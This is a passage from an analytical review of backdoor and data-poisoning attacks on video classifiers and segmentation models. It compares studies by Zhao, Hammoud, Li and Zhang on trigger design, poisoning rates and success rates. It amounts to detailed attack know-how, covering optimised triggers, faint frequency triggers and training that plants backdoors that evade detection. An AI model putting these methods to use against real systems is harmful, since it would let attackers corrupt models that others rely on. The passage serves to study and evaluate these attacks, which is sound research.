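| HMDB-51 | Universal | 69.2% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

Optimising the trigger accounts for most of the effect. The random-pattern control shows that a flickering patch alone is not enough. The small non-zero rates in the static and random rows are weak evidence that those triggers work, because the clean I3D model already misclassifies 36.6% of HMDB-51 test videos. If these errors were spread evenly over the 50 wrong classes, the model would assign about 0.7% of the other classes' videos to any given class without a trigger.

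Noise has no consistent effect on the static and random triggers, but it adds 12 to 21 points to the universal trigger. The choice between the two kinds of noise matters less. "Targeted" noise did better on UCF-101, as Turner's explanation would suggest, but uniform noise did better on HMDB-51 by 0.7 points, or about ten videos, given 30 test clips in each of the 50 other classes.

The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs. The baseline attack on the eye-makeup class scores 1.1% in the main comparison but 0.0% in the ablation, with what appear to be identical settings, which hints at how much results vary. Noise of about one point would not change the main result, but the variation is harder to estimate at success rates of 60% to 80%, where differences between training runs can have a much larger effect. Every model in the table was trained on poisoned data, so the ablation cannot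 show how much of the 61.1% success rate the trigger would have achieved against a clean model.

### Trigger size and two misprints

Zhao and colleagues varied the trigger's size while poisoning 30% of the target class. As the trigger grew, the attack's success rate rose quickly and then levelled off, while the baseline's stayed close to zero even at 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives their figures for I3D on UCF-101, along with the patch's share of the frame, calculated from its dimensions.

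| Side of the trigger | Share of the frame | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.51% | 61.2% |
| 20 pixels | 0.80% | 82.2% |
| 28 pixels | 1.56% | 93.7% |

These results include the "targeted" noise. A 16-pixel trigger with the noise (61.2%) is about as effective as a 20-pixel trigger without it (61.1%), so the noise lets the attacker shrink the patch's area by about a third. This helps an attacker who wants the patch to go unnoticed. A 28-pixel patch has nearly twice the area of a 20-pixel one, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that larger triggers are more conspicuous.

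The paper gives the area of the 16-by-16-pixel trigger as 0.005% of the image, but the correct figure is about 0.51%. The trigger has 256 pixels and a 224-by-224 frame has 50,176, so the fraction is 0.0051. The reported figure is evidently this fraction with a percent sign added by mistake. The published conference version has the same error.

The poisoning rate of "0.001%" of the entire dataset is probably the same slip, since it would be less than one video. Read as a fraction rather than a percentage, and allowing for rounding, 0.001 could mean anything from 5 to 14 of the 9,537 training videos. By the paper's account, even 14 would be too few for the success rate reported with it.

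### Ten target classes

Most of the experiments use the first class in alphabetical order as the target, "apply eye makeup" in UCF-101 and "brush hair" in HMDB-51. Because a method tuned on one class might fail on others, Zhao and colleagues repeated the UCF-101 attack with ten target classes, each time with a 20-pixel trigger and 30% of the class poisoned.

| Target class | Baseline | Universal trigger |
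|---|---|---|
| Playing dhol (a drum) | 2.9% | 91.3% |
| Frisbee catch | 3.8% | 88.0% |
| Clean and jerk | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Tai chi | 2.6% | 86.0% |
| Punch | 0.6% | 82.5% |
| Apply eye makeup | 1.1% | 82.2% |
| Skiing | 0.0% | 81.7% |
| Biking | 0.5% | 76.2% |
| Long jump | 0.0% | 74.9% |
| Horse race | 0.1% | 70.2% |

The average is 82.1%, so eye makeup is a typical class. This is probably the most reassuring result in the paper, because it comes from ten separate triggers and ten separate training runs. The rates still differ by 21 percentage points between the easiest and hardest classes. The baseline's three best classes are all among the top four for the universal trigger. This may mean that videos tend to be misclassified into certain classes whatever the trigger, though clean and jerk does not fit the pattern.

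### Video models that also use motion

Zhao and colleagues tested a two-stream model, which adds a second I3D network for optical flow. They computed the trigger on the colour network only, pasted it into the videos, and then derived the optical flow from the poisoned videos with a standard algorithm. The flow network therefore received whatever apparent motion the trigger produced in the corner.

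The attack succeeded on 68.5% of videos against the colour network, 15.2% against the flow network and 54.7% against the two combined. The trigger was 20 pixels wide. The paper gives the poisoning percentage as 0.7, which must mean 70% of the target class, because 0.7% of 101 videos is less than one video. This share is much higher than in the other experiments, and the paper does not explain why. It is also at the edge of the range in which the attack works well, which is why the colour network's 68.5% is below the 82.2% of the main result.

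The researchers attribute the weak result on flow to the independence of the two kinds of input. The optimisation adjusts colours to change the colour network's output, but it does not control the movement that the flow algorithm computes from them. An attacker could try to optimise a second pattern for the flow network, but the researchers did not test one.

The combined rate is much closer to the colour network's rate than to the midpoint of the two, about 42%. When the networks' outputs are averaged, the more confident network has more influence on the result. For example, the colour network might give the target class 0.80 and the true class 0.10, while the flow network gives them 0.05 and 0.60. The averages are then 0.425 and 0.35, so the target class wins even though the flow network was right. Adding optical flow therefore reduces the attack's success but does not stop it.

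### Still images

If the method works by using a pattern the model already tends to associate with the target class, it should help with images too. Zhao and colleagues tested this on all 20 classes of VOC2012, using a ResNet50 classifier and 224-by-224-pixel images. They chose five target classes at random: aeroplane, bus, dining table, potted plant and TV monitor. The trigger was 30 pixels wide and covered 1.8% of the image, and they halved the limit on the noise to 8. They added the same noise in the baseline attack, so the two attacks differed only in the trigger. They poisoned up to 30% of the target class and report that the universal trigger clearly improved on the fixed one.

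This comparison is fairer than it may look, since the image attack was designed for images. It also suggests that the method's advantage has little to do with video. The optimisation makes no special use of time, and the same algorithm runs on a photograph treated as a single-frame video.

Luo and colleagues later provided independent support by building both aims into one system for images. They train a network to generate a different faint trigger for each image, covering the whole image. Its loss has one term that pushes images of other classes towards the target class, one that pushes images of the target class away from it, and one that keeps the change hard to see. The same network generates the triggers for both the poisoned training images and the altered test images. On Imagenette, with 5% of the whole training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 98.98% of the time with changes of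 at most 30 per colour value. Random noise over the whole image, with changes of up to 40, succeeded 41.29% of the time.

Optimised triggers therefore outperform unoptimised ones on images too, though by less than on UCF-101, where random patterns barely worked. Random noise that fills the image is presumably much easier for a network to learn than a random patch covering 0.8% of it, and Imagenette has only ten classes.

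## Whether the trigger is a learned backdoor or a test-time adversarial pattern

Zhao and colleagues computed a square trigger to fool a model they had trained on clean videos. The same trigger might also fool a clean model that somebody else trains. In that case, part of the 82.2% success rate on UCF-101 would not come from poisoned data.

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes a trained model misclassify many different inputs. It exploits what the model learned from ordinary examples, so the attacker does not have to alter the training data. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, works because the model was trained on poisoned data. In the BadNets experiment, the network associated a yellow square with speed limits only because the attackers had trained it to do so.

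Zhao and colleagues distinguish backdoor triggers from adversarial patterns by how the attacker uses them, but a poisoned model could respond to the pattern because it learned the trigger during training, because the pattern works as an adversarial perturbation at test time, or for both reasons.

Removing every poisoned video before training would prevent an ordinary backdoor, but it would not stop a pattern that already fools clean models. This difference also affects the comparison with the baseline attack, whose fixed square was not optimised against any model and so lacked that advantage.

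### The missing measurement

The direct test is simple. Train a second model on clean data, with the same architecture and settings as the victim's but independently of the model the attacker used. Paste the trigger into test videos from the other classes and measure the attack success rate. Then do the same with the poisoned model and subtract:

$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\theta_{\text{poisoned}}, t) - \text{ASR}(\theta_{\text{clean}}, t).$$

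The clean model has to be independent of the model the attacker fitted the trigger to, because the trigger would probably work better on that model than on any other. A careful version of the test would add a control model trained on videos with the enhancing perturbation but no trigger, since the perturbation alone might change how likely the model is to predict the target class.

The text of the 2020 paper gives no success rate for any trigger, including the optimised one, on a clean model. The horizontal axis of its poisoning plot starts at zero, but the text gives no value for that point. A static or random square reached a success rate of at most 3.8% on UCF-101 even after poisoning, so poisoning with an arbitrary pattern achieves very little.

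The toy logistic model used earlier shows how the two effects could combine. If a test video has a content score of −3 and an optimised trigger adds 2 on a clean model, the probability of the target class is $\sigma(-1)$, or 0.27, and the attack fails. If poisoning adds another 2, the probability rises to $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73, and the attack succeeds. A fixed square that adds 0 on a clean model and gains the same 2 from poisoning reaches only 0.27. The attack in this example therefore needs both optimisation and poisoning. A low success rate on a clean model would show that an attack needs poisoning, but not that the trigger's effect before poisoning is unimportant.

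There is reason to expect the trigger to have some success on a clean model. The attacker's and victim's I3D models start from the same Kinetics weights, so they probably remain similar after fine-tuning. The two models in the CNN+LSTM experiments have even more in common because they use the same frozen image network. The trigger produces the same features in a given frame on both, and only the part that processes the sequence differs.

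Other results in the paper suggest that the victim model learns something from the poison. Adding "targeted" noise to the poisoned videos raised the attack's success rate on UCF-101 from 61.1% to 82.2%. The noise appears only in training videos, so unless the 21-point gain is chance variation between training runs, it came from what the model learned.

The optical-flow network provides a weaker hint. Nobody optimised the trigger against it, but after training on poisoned videos it assigned 15.2% of videos to the target class. This may be the paper's closest measurement of what a network learns from the poisoned data alone, although the run poisoned 70% of the target class.

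### More poison can weaken the attack

Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of the target class that they poisoned, keeping the trigger at 20 by 20 pixels. The success rate rose and then fell. The table gives the reported rates, with approximate video counts for a target class of 101 training videos in UCF-101.

| Share of target class poisoned | Poisoned videos | Clean videos left | Attack success rate |
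|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 81 | over 60% |
| 30% | 30 | 71 | 82.2% |
| 70% | 71 | 30 | over 60% |
| 100% | 101 | 0 | nearly 0% |

Outside the range from 20% to 70%, the rate dropped steeply. The drop at the lower end is evidence for a learned backdoor. If the trigger worked as well on clean models as on poisoned ones, the rate would be high even with little poisoning.

Two other statements in the paper seem to support the opposite conclusion, but neither is much use as evidence. One is the 68.1% success rate with "0.001%" of the dataset poisoned. Taken literally, this would be a result for a clean model, but the percentage is probably a misprint. The other is a success rate above 40% with less than 1% of the data poisoned. The whole target class makes up only about 1% of the training set, so that range covers nearly the entire curve.

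The collapse at 100% is harder to explain. An ordinary backdoor's trigger should be most useful to the model when every example of the class carries it. In the earlier image experiments with a fixed trigger, poisoning the entire class did make the model rely on the trigger completely.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that their trigger behaves differently because it reflects the "inherent pattern" of the target class. They suggest that when few clean videos remain, the model learns almost nothing about the original features of the class and instead learns new features that are more salient than a trigger computed on a clean model. *System and Method for Video Backdoor Attack* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a US patent assigned to Fudan that covers the same method, repeats the curve and this explanation.

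If they are right, the trigger depends on something the victim model has to learn from clean videos. The trigger imitates the class, and the poison reinforces a response that ordinary training has already begun to produce. It would then be a hybrid of a learned backdoor and a test-time adversarial pattern. The left side of the curve would show the learned part, and the right side would show the dependence on natural features.

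The explanation leaves open what the "new features" are, and they could be the enhancing perturbation. At 100%, every training video of people applying eye makeup contains noise computed from the same clean model, spread over the whole picture. The model may learn to recognise the class by that noise. If so, the attack would fail on test videos, which contain the trigger but not the noise, even if the trigger had nothing to do with natural features. Measuring the curve again without the noise would help decide between the two explanations, but the paper compares attacks with and without noise only at 30%.

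The model's accuracy on clean videos of the target class would also help. If the model has learned nothing about what applying eye makeup looks like, it should fail on those videos. The paper reports that overall clean accuracy did not obviously decline, but with 101 classes of roughly equal size, failing on every video in one class would lower overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

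### Attacking a clean video model through queries

Members of the same group had already shown that an attacker can change a video model's predictions without poisoning the model. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) attacked I3D and CNN+LSTM classifiers, the same two types that the backdoor study later used. They presented their method, V-BAD, as the first black-box attack on video models. The attacker can submit a video and see the top label and its probability, but cannot see the parameters or compute gradients.

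Without gradients, the attacker has to estimate how changes to the input affect the output. Doing this one value at a time is impractical for video, because a clip of 64 colour frames at 224 by 224 pixels contains about 9.6 million values. V-BAD reduces this problem.

1. Run the frames through a public image classifier, and compute a rough perturbation that moves their features towards those of a video from the target class.
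2. Divide this perturbation into patches.
3. Assign each patch a weight. Estimate the best weights by trying random combinations on the target model, each with its mirror image, and favouring those that lower the loss.
4. Move every value of the video one small step in the direction given by the weighted patches, keep the total change within a fixed limit, and repeat.

The attacker therefore estimates one number per patch instead of one per pixel. A targeted attack is harder because the model reveals only its top label, so the attacker can't see the target class's probability unless that class is already on top. Jiang and colleagues therefore start from a video from the target class and gradually move it towards the video they want the model to misclassify, keeping the target class on top at each step.

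V-BAD succeeded in more than 93% of targeted attacks on three datasets, with an average of 34,000 to 84,000 queries per video. So a clean video model can be highly vulnerable to targeted attacks. But the V-BAD attacker computes a new perturbation for each video and may alter every pixel, whereas the backdoor attacker adds the same small square to every video and makes no queries. V-BAD's success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the square would work on a clean model.

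In the first step, Jiang and colleagues computed perturbations on an image classifier. These transferred to video models well enough to guide the search, although the team had to correct them by querying the target model. The backdoor trigger's transfer is easier because it is between two models of the same architecture, but the only correction for the victim's model comes from the poisoned training.

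### Patterns in clean and backdoored networks

A year after the video paper, several of its researchers studied the patterns that image classifiers associate with each class (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2021, *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*). They searched for a small set of pixels that makes a model predict a given class when pasted onto pictures of anything else. The trigger algorithm optimises pixel values at a fixed location, whereas this method takes the pixel values from an existing picture, called the canvas, and optimises the location.

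Let $x_c$ be the canvas, $x_n$ a picture from another class and $m$ a mask with values between 0 and 1. The mixed picture is

$$\tilde{x} = m * x_c + (1-m) * x_n,$$

and the search adjusts the mask to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f_y(\tilde{x}) + \alpha \frac{1}{n}\|m\|_1,$$

where $f_y$ is the model's probability for the chosen class $y$, and $n$ is the size of the picture. The first term rewards masks that produce the chosen class. The second penalises large masks, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. After five passes over a fifth of the test images, the researchers kept only the pixels with the highest mask values, for example the top 5%. They usually tried five canvases per class and kept the best pattern.

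A pattern's predictive power is the share of other-class pictures it makes the model assign to the chosen class, divided by the model's accuracy on real pictures of that class. The ratio can exceed 1. A pattern for "chain" scored 2.65 because it made the model assign about 69% of other pictures to that class, while the model recognised only 26% of real chains. The table gives average results for ResNet-50 models trained on clean data.

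| Pattern size (share of image) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (50 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 2% | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 3% | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The researchers then applied the method to models with a BadNets backdoor, attacking each CIFAR-10 class in turn. They limited the patterns to 1% of the image. On these models the search recovered patterns that resembled the planted trigger, very closely when training had not included random shifts, crops and flips. The recovered patterns were highly predictive on the backdoored models, although natural patterns of the same size had almost no effect on clean ones. (Models trained to resist adversarial noise showed simpler shapes than ordinary models and less background noise.)

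The researchers also swapped patterns between models. Patterns from clean models worked on backdoored ones, but not the other way around. They conclude that a small, highly predictive pattern that does not transfer is a sign that the model has learned something unnatural.

Applying this criterion to the video trigger would require the missing measurement. The trigger covers 0.8% of the frame, a size at which natural patterns hardly affect clean image models, which suggests that the attack's success comes mostly from poisoning. But the attacker chose every pixel of the trigger to fool a clean model, while natural patterns come from ordinary pictures, so the trigger could be much more effective at the same size. It could also transfer in both directions, which may partly explain why the detection method Neural Cleanse did not flag the poisoned video model.

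In the first of the 2021 study's two experiments with optimised pixel values, Zhao and colleagues computed universal adversarial perturbations for each class on clean models. When each colour value could change by at most 16, the perturbations made the models classify 96.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 68.3% of ImageNet images as the chosen class. A limit of 32 raised the figures to 98.2% and 94.4%. A universal pattern can thus succeed about as often as a backdoor, without any poisoning of the training data. However, these patterns covered the whole image, and the researchers computed them using test images and the same model they attacked.

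In the second experiment, they optimised the canvas together with the mask and kept 5% of the pixels. This made little difference on average for the three CIFAR-10 classes they report, but it lowered predictive power for all three ImageNet classes, from 0.55 to 0.16 for tabby cats. They say this is partly because the search perturbs the whole canvas and then discards 95% of it. The trigger algorithm optimises exactly the pixels it keeps, so this result probably understates what such a trigger could do to a clean model.

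Most of the surviving pixels lay in the four corners of the image, which the researchers describe as the regions the network has learned least about and is most vulnerable in. The video trigger sits in the bottom right corner, which would be a favourable place for a test-time attack if video models have the same weakness.

The two papers' explanations are also in some tension. In 2020 the researchers attributed the collapse at 100% poisoning to the optimised trigger reflecting the inherent pattern of its class. In 2021 they argued that universal adversarial perturbations exploit the "unlearned" space of a network, whereas natural patterns show what it has learned well. On ImageNet the optimised canvases showed no meaningful shapes. Both explanations could be true, since a pattern can produce the internal features of a class without looking like that class to a person. But the later paper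 gives some reason to doubt that the trigger works by imitating natural features.

The 2021 study also says that models trained on clean data may have "backdoors" triggered by the class-wise patterns. Nobody planted those patterns, so they are not backdoors under the definition used here.

### Measurements from later attacks

Later research on images gives some idea of how much poisoning can add to an optimised trigger. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) used universal adversarial perturbations as triggers in clean-label attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. A naive adaptation did not achieve consistently high success. That also required crafting the poisoned images by gradient alignment, which alters them so that training on them pushes the model's parameters in the direction the attacker wants. This crafting would hardly have mattered if the triggers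 had fooled clean models nearly every time.

Yin and colleagues report the missing type of baseline for one of their own attacks. They trained a network to generate a faint noise trigger for any image and any chosen class. The network first learned to make images from other classes look like the chosen class to a clean ResNet18, which is also the aim of the video trigger. A second stage adjusted the noise for images already in that class. They then tested the triggers on two other types of model, using ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

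| Victim model | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 29.72% | 99.34% |
| DenseNet121 | 27.28% | 99.46% |

Poisoning only 0.4% of the training images raised the attack success rate (ASR) by about 70 percentage points. But models with no backdoor also misclassified more than a quarter of the test images as the attacker intended, so an ASR measured only after poisoning overstates the backdoor's effect.

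These figures do not carry over directly to the video attack. Yin's triggers cover the whole image and differ between images, which should make them stronger than a small fixed square. But they had to transfer from ResNet18 to a different architecture. Zhao and colleagues' trigger only had to transfer between models with the same architecture and pretrained weights, which could raise its success rate on a clean model above 30%.

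## Whether image backdoors fail on video

In 2020 Zhao and colleagues wrote that existing image backdoor attacks are "far less effective on videos", and listed four conditions, including correct labels, under which such attacks are likely to fail. They tested one image attack, Turner's clean-label patch, which succeeded 1.1% of the time with 30 poisoned videos in UCF-101. The attacker in that test changed no labels and had no control over the victim's training. Two later teams gave the attacker more freedom and found that image backdoors work very well on video.

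### Image triggers with changed labels

Hammoud and colleagues, most of them at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, call the 2020 conclusion disappointing and say it held back research on video backdoors. They object that it rests only on tests of visible patches on correctly labelled videos. This is accurate, since the fixed, random and optimised triggers in the 2020 paper are all small squares in a corner.

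Hammoud's team took its threat model from BadNets, where the attacker trains the model for the victim and can change labels and decide how much to poison. The team poisoned 10% of the whole training set. As in 2020, the victim model was an I3D network pretrained on Kinetics and the target was the first class of each dataset, but the network took 32 frames per video instead of 64.

The team extended five image attacks to video in two ways. The static extension makes the same change to every frame, while the dynamic extension varies it from frame to frame. The table gives attack success rates, with the static result first.

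| Attack | Change to each frame | What varies in the dynamic version | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Pastes in a patch | Position of the patch | 99.63% / 99.97% | 98.89% / 99.54% |
| Blend | Mixes in a second picture | Fresh random noise replaces the picture | 99.26% / 99.44% | 86.73% / 95.95% |
| SIG | Adds a wave pattern | Frequency of the wave | 99.97% / 100% | 99.80% / 100% |
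| WaNet | Warps the frame slightly | Direction and amount of warping | 99.84% / 99.79% | 99.61% / 99.80% |
| FTrojan | Alters two of the frame's frequency components | Which components it alters | 99.34% / 99.34% | 97.52% / 98.69% |

The backdoors barely changed clean accuracy on UCF-101. The clean model scored 93.95%, and all ten backdoored models scored between 93.95% and 94.29%.

Hammoud and colleagues' results support their claim that dynamic extension almost always improves success rate, but not their claim that it does the same for clean accuracy. Across the three datasets, UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-Sounds, the success rate rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, while clean accuracy rose in 5 and fell in 8. Most of the differences are tiny. The largest gain in success rate, nine points for Blend on HMDB-51, comes from replacing a picture with random noise, so that comparison is between two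 different triggers.

These results refute the general claim that image backdoors fail on video. They are much weaker evidence about the attack that Zhao's team tested, which used far less poison. Ten percent of the UCF-101 training set is about 950 videos. If the attacker picks them at random and relabels them as the target class, that class grows from 101 videos to about 1,045, and roughly nine in ten of those carry the trigger. In the 2020 attack, 30 of the target class's 101 videos carried it.

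In the toy logistic model used earlier, one mislabelled video raised the trigger's weight as much as nineteen correctly labelled ones without noise. Hammoud's experiments also used 32 times as many poisoned videos, so the initial push on the trigger's weight would be about 600 times as strong as in the other experiment. If noise made the content of the correctly labelled videos misleading, the ratio would fall to about 32. The numbers are invented, but they give an idea of how far apart the two experiments are.

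### Glitches and sounds as triggers

Hammoud and colleagues also tried three triggers that look like ordinary faults in a video. On UCF-101, frame lag succeeded 97.20% of the time, a compression glitch 99.87% and motion blur 99.92%. The rates on the other two datasets were all above 97%. A reviewer who saw a blurred training clip would probably attribute the blur to the camera. However, a video with a genuine fault might set off the backdoor by accident, which is a disadvantage for the attacker.

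Success rates were also high on two other networks, SlowFast and TSM, so the choice of I3D does not explain them. On UCF-101, the team tested three of the image triggers and all three glitches against both networks, and every success rate was between 97.8% and 100%. The lag trigger worked 97.96% of the time even on TSM, which is built on two-dimensional filters.

By default, the researchers put the trigger into all 32 frames that the model receives. An attacker who trained the model knows how it samples and crops videos, and can submit a clip of the right size. But a system might require longer videos and sample frames from them, which could leave out most of the altered ones. So the team trained models with the trigger in 1, 8, 16 or all 32 frames and tested each with different numbers of altered frames. Training with a single altered frame worked best overall. A model that has learned to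 respond to one altered frame also responds when there are more.

The audio experiments used Kinetics-Sounds, a subset of Kinetics whose classes can be recognised by ear. One trigger, a quiet 800 Hz tone, succeeded 96.36% of the time, and the other, noise between 5 and 6 kHz, succeeded 95.96% of the time. However, the audio model was a poor classifier even before the attack, with a clean accuracy of 49.21%.

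When a system uses both picture and sound, the attack's success rate depends on how the system combines them. Early fusion joins the features from the video and audio networks and trains one classifier on them. Late fusion combines the networks' separate predictions by adding their scores. The table gives the range of success rates over the eight video triggers and two audio triggers.

| What the attacker poisons | Late fusion | Early fusion |
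|---|---|---|
| Video only | 63.4%–75.1% | 98.2%–99.8% |
| Audio only | 71.0%–77.9% | 92.2%–93.7% |
| Both | 99.3%–100% | 99.8%–100% |

Hammoud and colleagues claim in their abstract that attacking one of the two is enough for a high success rate, but in their discussion they limit this to early fusion. The late-fusion results resemble what Zhao's team found with optical flow, where averaging a strongly affected network with a weakly affected one lowered the success rate to 54.7%. Hammoud and colleagues suggest that a customer could use this by outsourcing only the most expensive network and training the other in-house.

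### A faint trigger spread over the whole video

Li and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University accept that these attacks work, but object that people can see some of the triggers and that defenses that examine single frames can catch them. Their own attack, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, hides the trigger in the video's frequencies.

A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. For a video, each wave extends across the height and width of the picture and through time. Write $b_n$ for the $n$-th wave and $r_n$ for its strength in the video $v$, so that $v = \sum_n r_n b_n$. The attacker picks a set $I$ of waves, adds a constant $\delta$ to the strength of each, and turns the sum back into a video:

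$$\tilde{v} = \Pi\Big(\sum_n \big(r_n + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[n \in I]\big)\, b_n\Big).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[n \in I]$ is 1 for the selected waves and 0 for the others, and $\Pi$ turns the result into valid pixel values. Every wave covers the whole clip, so changing one alters every pixel of every frame a little.

The main experiments change 6,250 waves out of about 1.6 million, with $\delta = 50{,}000$. That sounds enormous, but under the usual scaling each wave shifts a pixel by at most 0.03 on the 0-to-255 scale. The published image-quality score for the worst-affected part of the frame corresponds to a typical change of about 2. (One printed setting is odd. The paper numbers the selected time frequencies 35 to 44, but a 32-frame clip has only 32 of them, numbered 0 to 31. The researchers may have padded the clips or ordered the axes differently.)

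The attacker adds this trigger to 20% of the training videos in each class and relabels them as the target class. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) and the change in clean accuracy for four networks.

| Model | UCF-101: ASR | UCF-101: clean accuracy | HMDB-51: ASR | HMDB-51: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 97.9% | 84.5% → 81.0% | 97.6% | 60.6% → 59.8% |
| Res(2+1)D | 99.4% | 77.4% → 69.9% | 99.6% | 53.6% → 53.0% |
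| S3D | 96.9% | 90.6% → 90.3% | 90.4% | 69.3% → 67.5% |
| I3D | 97.3% | 89.0% → 87.5% | 85.0% | 66.6% → 59.0% |

On 50 classes of a Greek sign-language dataset, all four success rates were at least 99.5%. However, clean accuracy fell by more than seven points in two of the eight cases above, and a user who had a reference accuracy to compare against might notice the drop.

Li and colleagues also ran the five image triggers on SlowFast, again with 20% of UCF-101 poisoned. BadNets reached 98.6%, Blend 99.4%, SIG 99.9%, WaNet 95.3% and FTrojan 83.4%. Li's team, working in a separate laboratory, largely confirmed Hammoud's result, although they adjusted the attacks' settings to make them effective.

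Their experiments with fewer poisoned videos are probably more informative. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the frequency trigger still succeeded more than 90% of the time on SlowFast and Res(2+1)D. At 1%, or about 95 videos, it succeeded around 80% of the time on Res(2+1)D, but the other three networks had difficulty learning it. So even an attacker who changes labels can fail on video if the trigger is faint and few videos are poisoned.

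When the researchers shifted the altered frequencies at test time, frequencies lower than those used in training still activated the backdoor, which they call collateral damage. They think clipping pixel values to the valid range leaves faint traces at other frequencies, which the network also learns to associate with the target class.

### Two criticisms of the 2020 attack

Li and colleagues criticize Zhao's team for "impractically" assuming that the attacker has access to the clean training set. But this objection about access also applies to Li's team, since their own threat model gives the attacker access to the training set and their experiments alter a fifth of the videos in every class.

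The 2020 attacker uses that access to train a copy of the victim's network, while Li's attacker chooses the frequencies without using any model. An outsider could in principle add the trigger this way to their own footage and upload the results, though somebody would still have to accept the wrong labels. In the main experiments, though, Li's attacker knows how the victim reduces each video to 32 frames. In a separate test, the team added the trigger to 32 frames and then discarded half of them, and the attack on S3D still succeeded 96.36% of the time.

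Their second criticism, that both earlier papers embed identical triggers in every frame, looks wrong for at least some of the triggers in each paper. Only the static versions of Hammoud's attacks do this. In the 2020 paper, the random trigger differs between frames, and the optimised one appears to as well.

A better version of the criticism would be that nobody had designed a trigger around the relation between frames. That applies to Hammoud's dynamic triggers, but it may not apply to the optimised trigger, because the attacker computes that trigger through a video network that processes all the frames together.

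### What the three studies disagree about

The table compares the main UCF-101 experiments.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Hammoud and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Correct | Changed | Changed |
| Share of the whole training set poisoned | 0.3% | 10% | 20% |
| Poisoned videos | 30 | About 950 | About 1,900 |
| Attacker controls training | No | Yes | No |
| Attacker knows the architecture | Yes | Yes | No |
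| Visibility of the trigger | Visible square in one corner | From a visible patch to faint changes and ordinary-looking glitches | Faint change over the whole video |
| ASR on I3D | 82.2% | 97.2%–100% | 97.3% |

The triggers' visibility is the hardest property to establish. Hammoud's team call Blend generally imperceptible, while Li's team count it among the triggers that are fairly obvious to the eye. Blend mixes a second picture into the original, and the two teams may have done so at different strengths. Li's team measured structural similarity, where 1 means an exact match, in the part of the frame where each trigger shows most. Their own trigger scored 0.972, FTrojan 0.982 and WaNet 0.842, while BadNets, Blend and SIG all scored below 0.52.

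The broad claim from 2020, that image backdoors fail on video, is wrong and conflicts with both later papers. Image triggers work on video when the attacker can change labels and poison a tenth of the data. But the later papers don't contradict the narrower finding that a fixed patch on 30 correctly labelled videos fails on UCF-101, because neither team's main experiments use correct labels. Hammoud and colleagues come close to making this distinction when they write that the earlier view is not necessarily true, "especially in the poisoned-label attack setup".

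The labels, the number of poisoned videos and the kind of trigger all changed at once, so these results don't show which accounts for the gap between 1.1% and 99%. One experiment could separate their effects by using a single I3D network, one target class and three triggers. The table shows which results the papers already report.

| Trigger | 30 videos, correct labels | 30 videos, changed labels | About 950 videos, changed labels |
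|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.0%–1.1% | ? | 99.6% |
| SIG, over the whole frame | ? | ? | 99.97% |
| Optimised patch | 82.2% | ? | ? |

The middle cell of the first row matters most. If 30 mislabelled videos with a fixed patch produced a working backdoor, correct labels would be the main obstacle. If they did not, the 2020 baseline failed at least partly because it had so few poisoned videos. Filling in the first cell for SIG would test Hammoud's objection about patches. SIG is a natural candidate because Barni, Kallas and Tondi designed it for images with correct labels.

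Neither result would show whether video itself makes backdoors harder to plant. To test that, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment on single frames from the same clips, using an image network of similar size and little enough poison to keep success rates well below 100%. At rates as high as Hammoud's, any extra difficulty due to video would be undetectable.

### Segmentation, video generation and driving

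More recent studies have moved on to video models whose output is not a single label. There, image triggers have had very mixed success.

Image backdoors failed almost completely on SAM2, a model that traces an object's outline through a video after the user marks the object with a point, a box or a mask. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to make the marked object disappear from the output whenever the trigger was present. Their attacker controls the fine-tuning and replaces the correct outlines of poisoned frames with empty ones, which is equivalent to changing labels. They poisoned 5% of the data and used four triggers, including FIBA, which changes low frequencies in each frame.

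Ordinary backdoor training succeeded 0% of the time with box or mask prompts on both test datasets, LVOS and DAVIS. With point prompts, it also succeeded 0% of the time on LVOS. The table gives the point-prompt results on DAVIS, where a clean model already returned an empty outline for 2.1% of triggered frames.

| Trigger | Ordinary backdoor training | Two-stage training |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.5% | 93.0% |
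| Blend | 3.4% | 95.3% |
| WaNet | 3.5% | 85.5% |
| FIBA | 4.0% | 64.9% |

The second column shows that the triggers themselves were not the problem. Two-stage training first trains the image encoder to represent triggered frames differently from clean ones, then trains the rest of the network to return an empty outline. Training only the rest of the network gave 3.9% with the BadNets patch, while training only the encoder gave 94.4% but considerably reduced ordinary accuracy.

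Zhang and colleagues also compared the directions of the encoder's gradients on clean and triggered frames. In ordinary training the two were mostly aligned, so training did little to make the encoder respond differently to the trigger. The user's prompt also kept directing the model to the real object. Clean-label attacks face a similar problem, because the model can learn to predict the label from the video's content with little reliance on the trigger.

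The failure is limited evidence that image backdoors don't work on video. The researchers fine-tuned for only five epochs at a low learning rate, and they count a frame as a success only if the outline is completely empty, so a trigger that removed most of an object would count as a failure. Their explanation also has little to do with video, so a still-image model that takes the same prompts might resist these triggers just as well.

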